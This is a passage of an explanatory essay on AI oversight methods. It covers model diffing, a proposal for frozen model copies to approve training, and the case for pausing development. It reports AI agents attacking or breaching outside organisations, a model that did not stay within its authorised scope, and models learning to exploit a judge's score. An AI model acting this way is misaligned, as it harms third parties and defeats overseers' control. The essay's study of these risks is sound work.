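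One proposed safeguard is a form of model diffing. It collects conversations from the old and new models, uses software to group them by content, and looks for groups that come mostly from one model. If 90 percent of the positive statements about geese came from the new model, training probably made it more likely to praise geese. A supervisor would need to understand only the difference in behaviour, not the repair. But the method can miss rare behaviour, and a model that labels the groups may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the data.

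The forum post *Consent-Based RL* proposes that models approve their own training. Before each update, a frozen copy of the original model would read the behaviour that training is about to reinforce and could reject it. If a delivery robot earned a high reward by driving over a pavement full of people, the copy would reject that behaviour. Copies from several stages of training would judge the same examples, and people would only need to examine the cases where the copies disagreed. Because each copy is frozen, it cannot become more lenient over time.

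Commenters on the post object that this gives the trained model one more score to exploit, because it will learn to produce behaviour that looks good to the judge. The original copy may also fail to recognise a harm that only the newer model understands, and agreement between copies is weak evidence if they share blind spots. The post expresses the hope that a well-aligned model would still describe a bad habit as bad after training had reinforced it, but nobody has tested this in the proposed loop. The idea seems worth trying as an extra filter, but a model's endorsement should not replace the human decision.

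### Slowing down until oversight catches up

All these proposals assume that supervisors can improve their methods as fast as the systems improve. Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Their agents could test hundreds of repairs because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Capabilities are easier to measure, so they may advance faster than the methods for checking them. Slowing down would give people time to build the missing tests, and it would matter most for systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

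The events of 2026 show that companies can pause training, at least for a while. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to its account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reports that the company will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. Reuters reports that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

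Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses followed failures that people had already noticed, so they are stronger evidence that the companies can react than that they would stop because their tests had become inadequate. Competition also discourages stopping. By February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

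Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which calls for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. So far each company has judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue. An outside evaluator who saw the same evidence could at least dispute that judgement, and would have more influence if it had the power to delay a training run.
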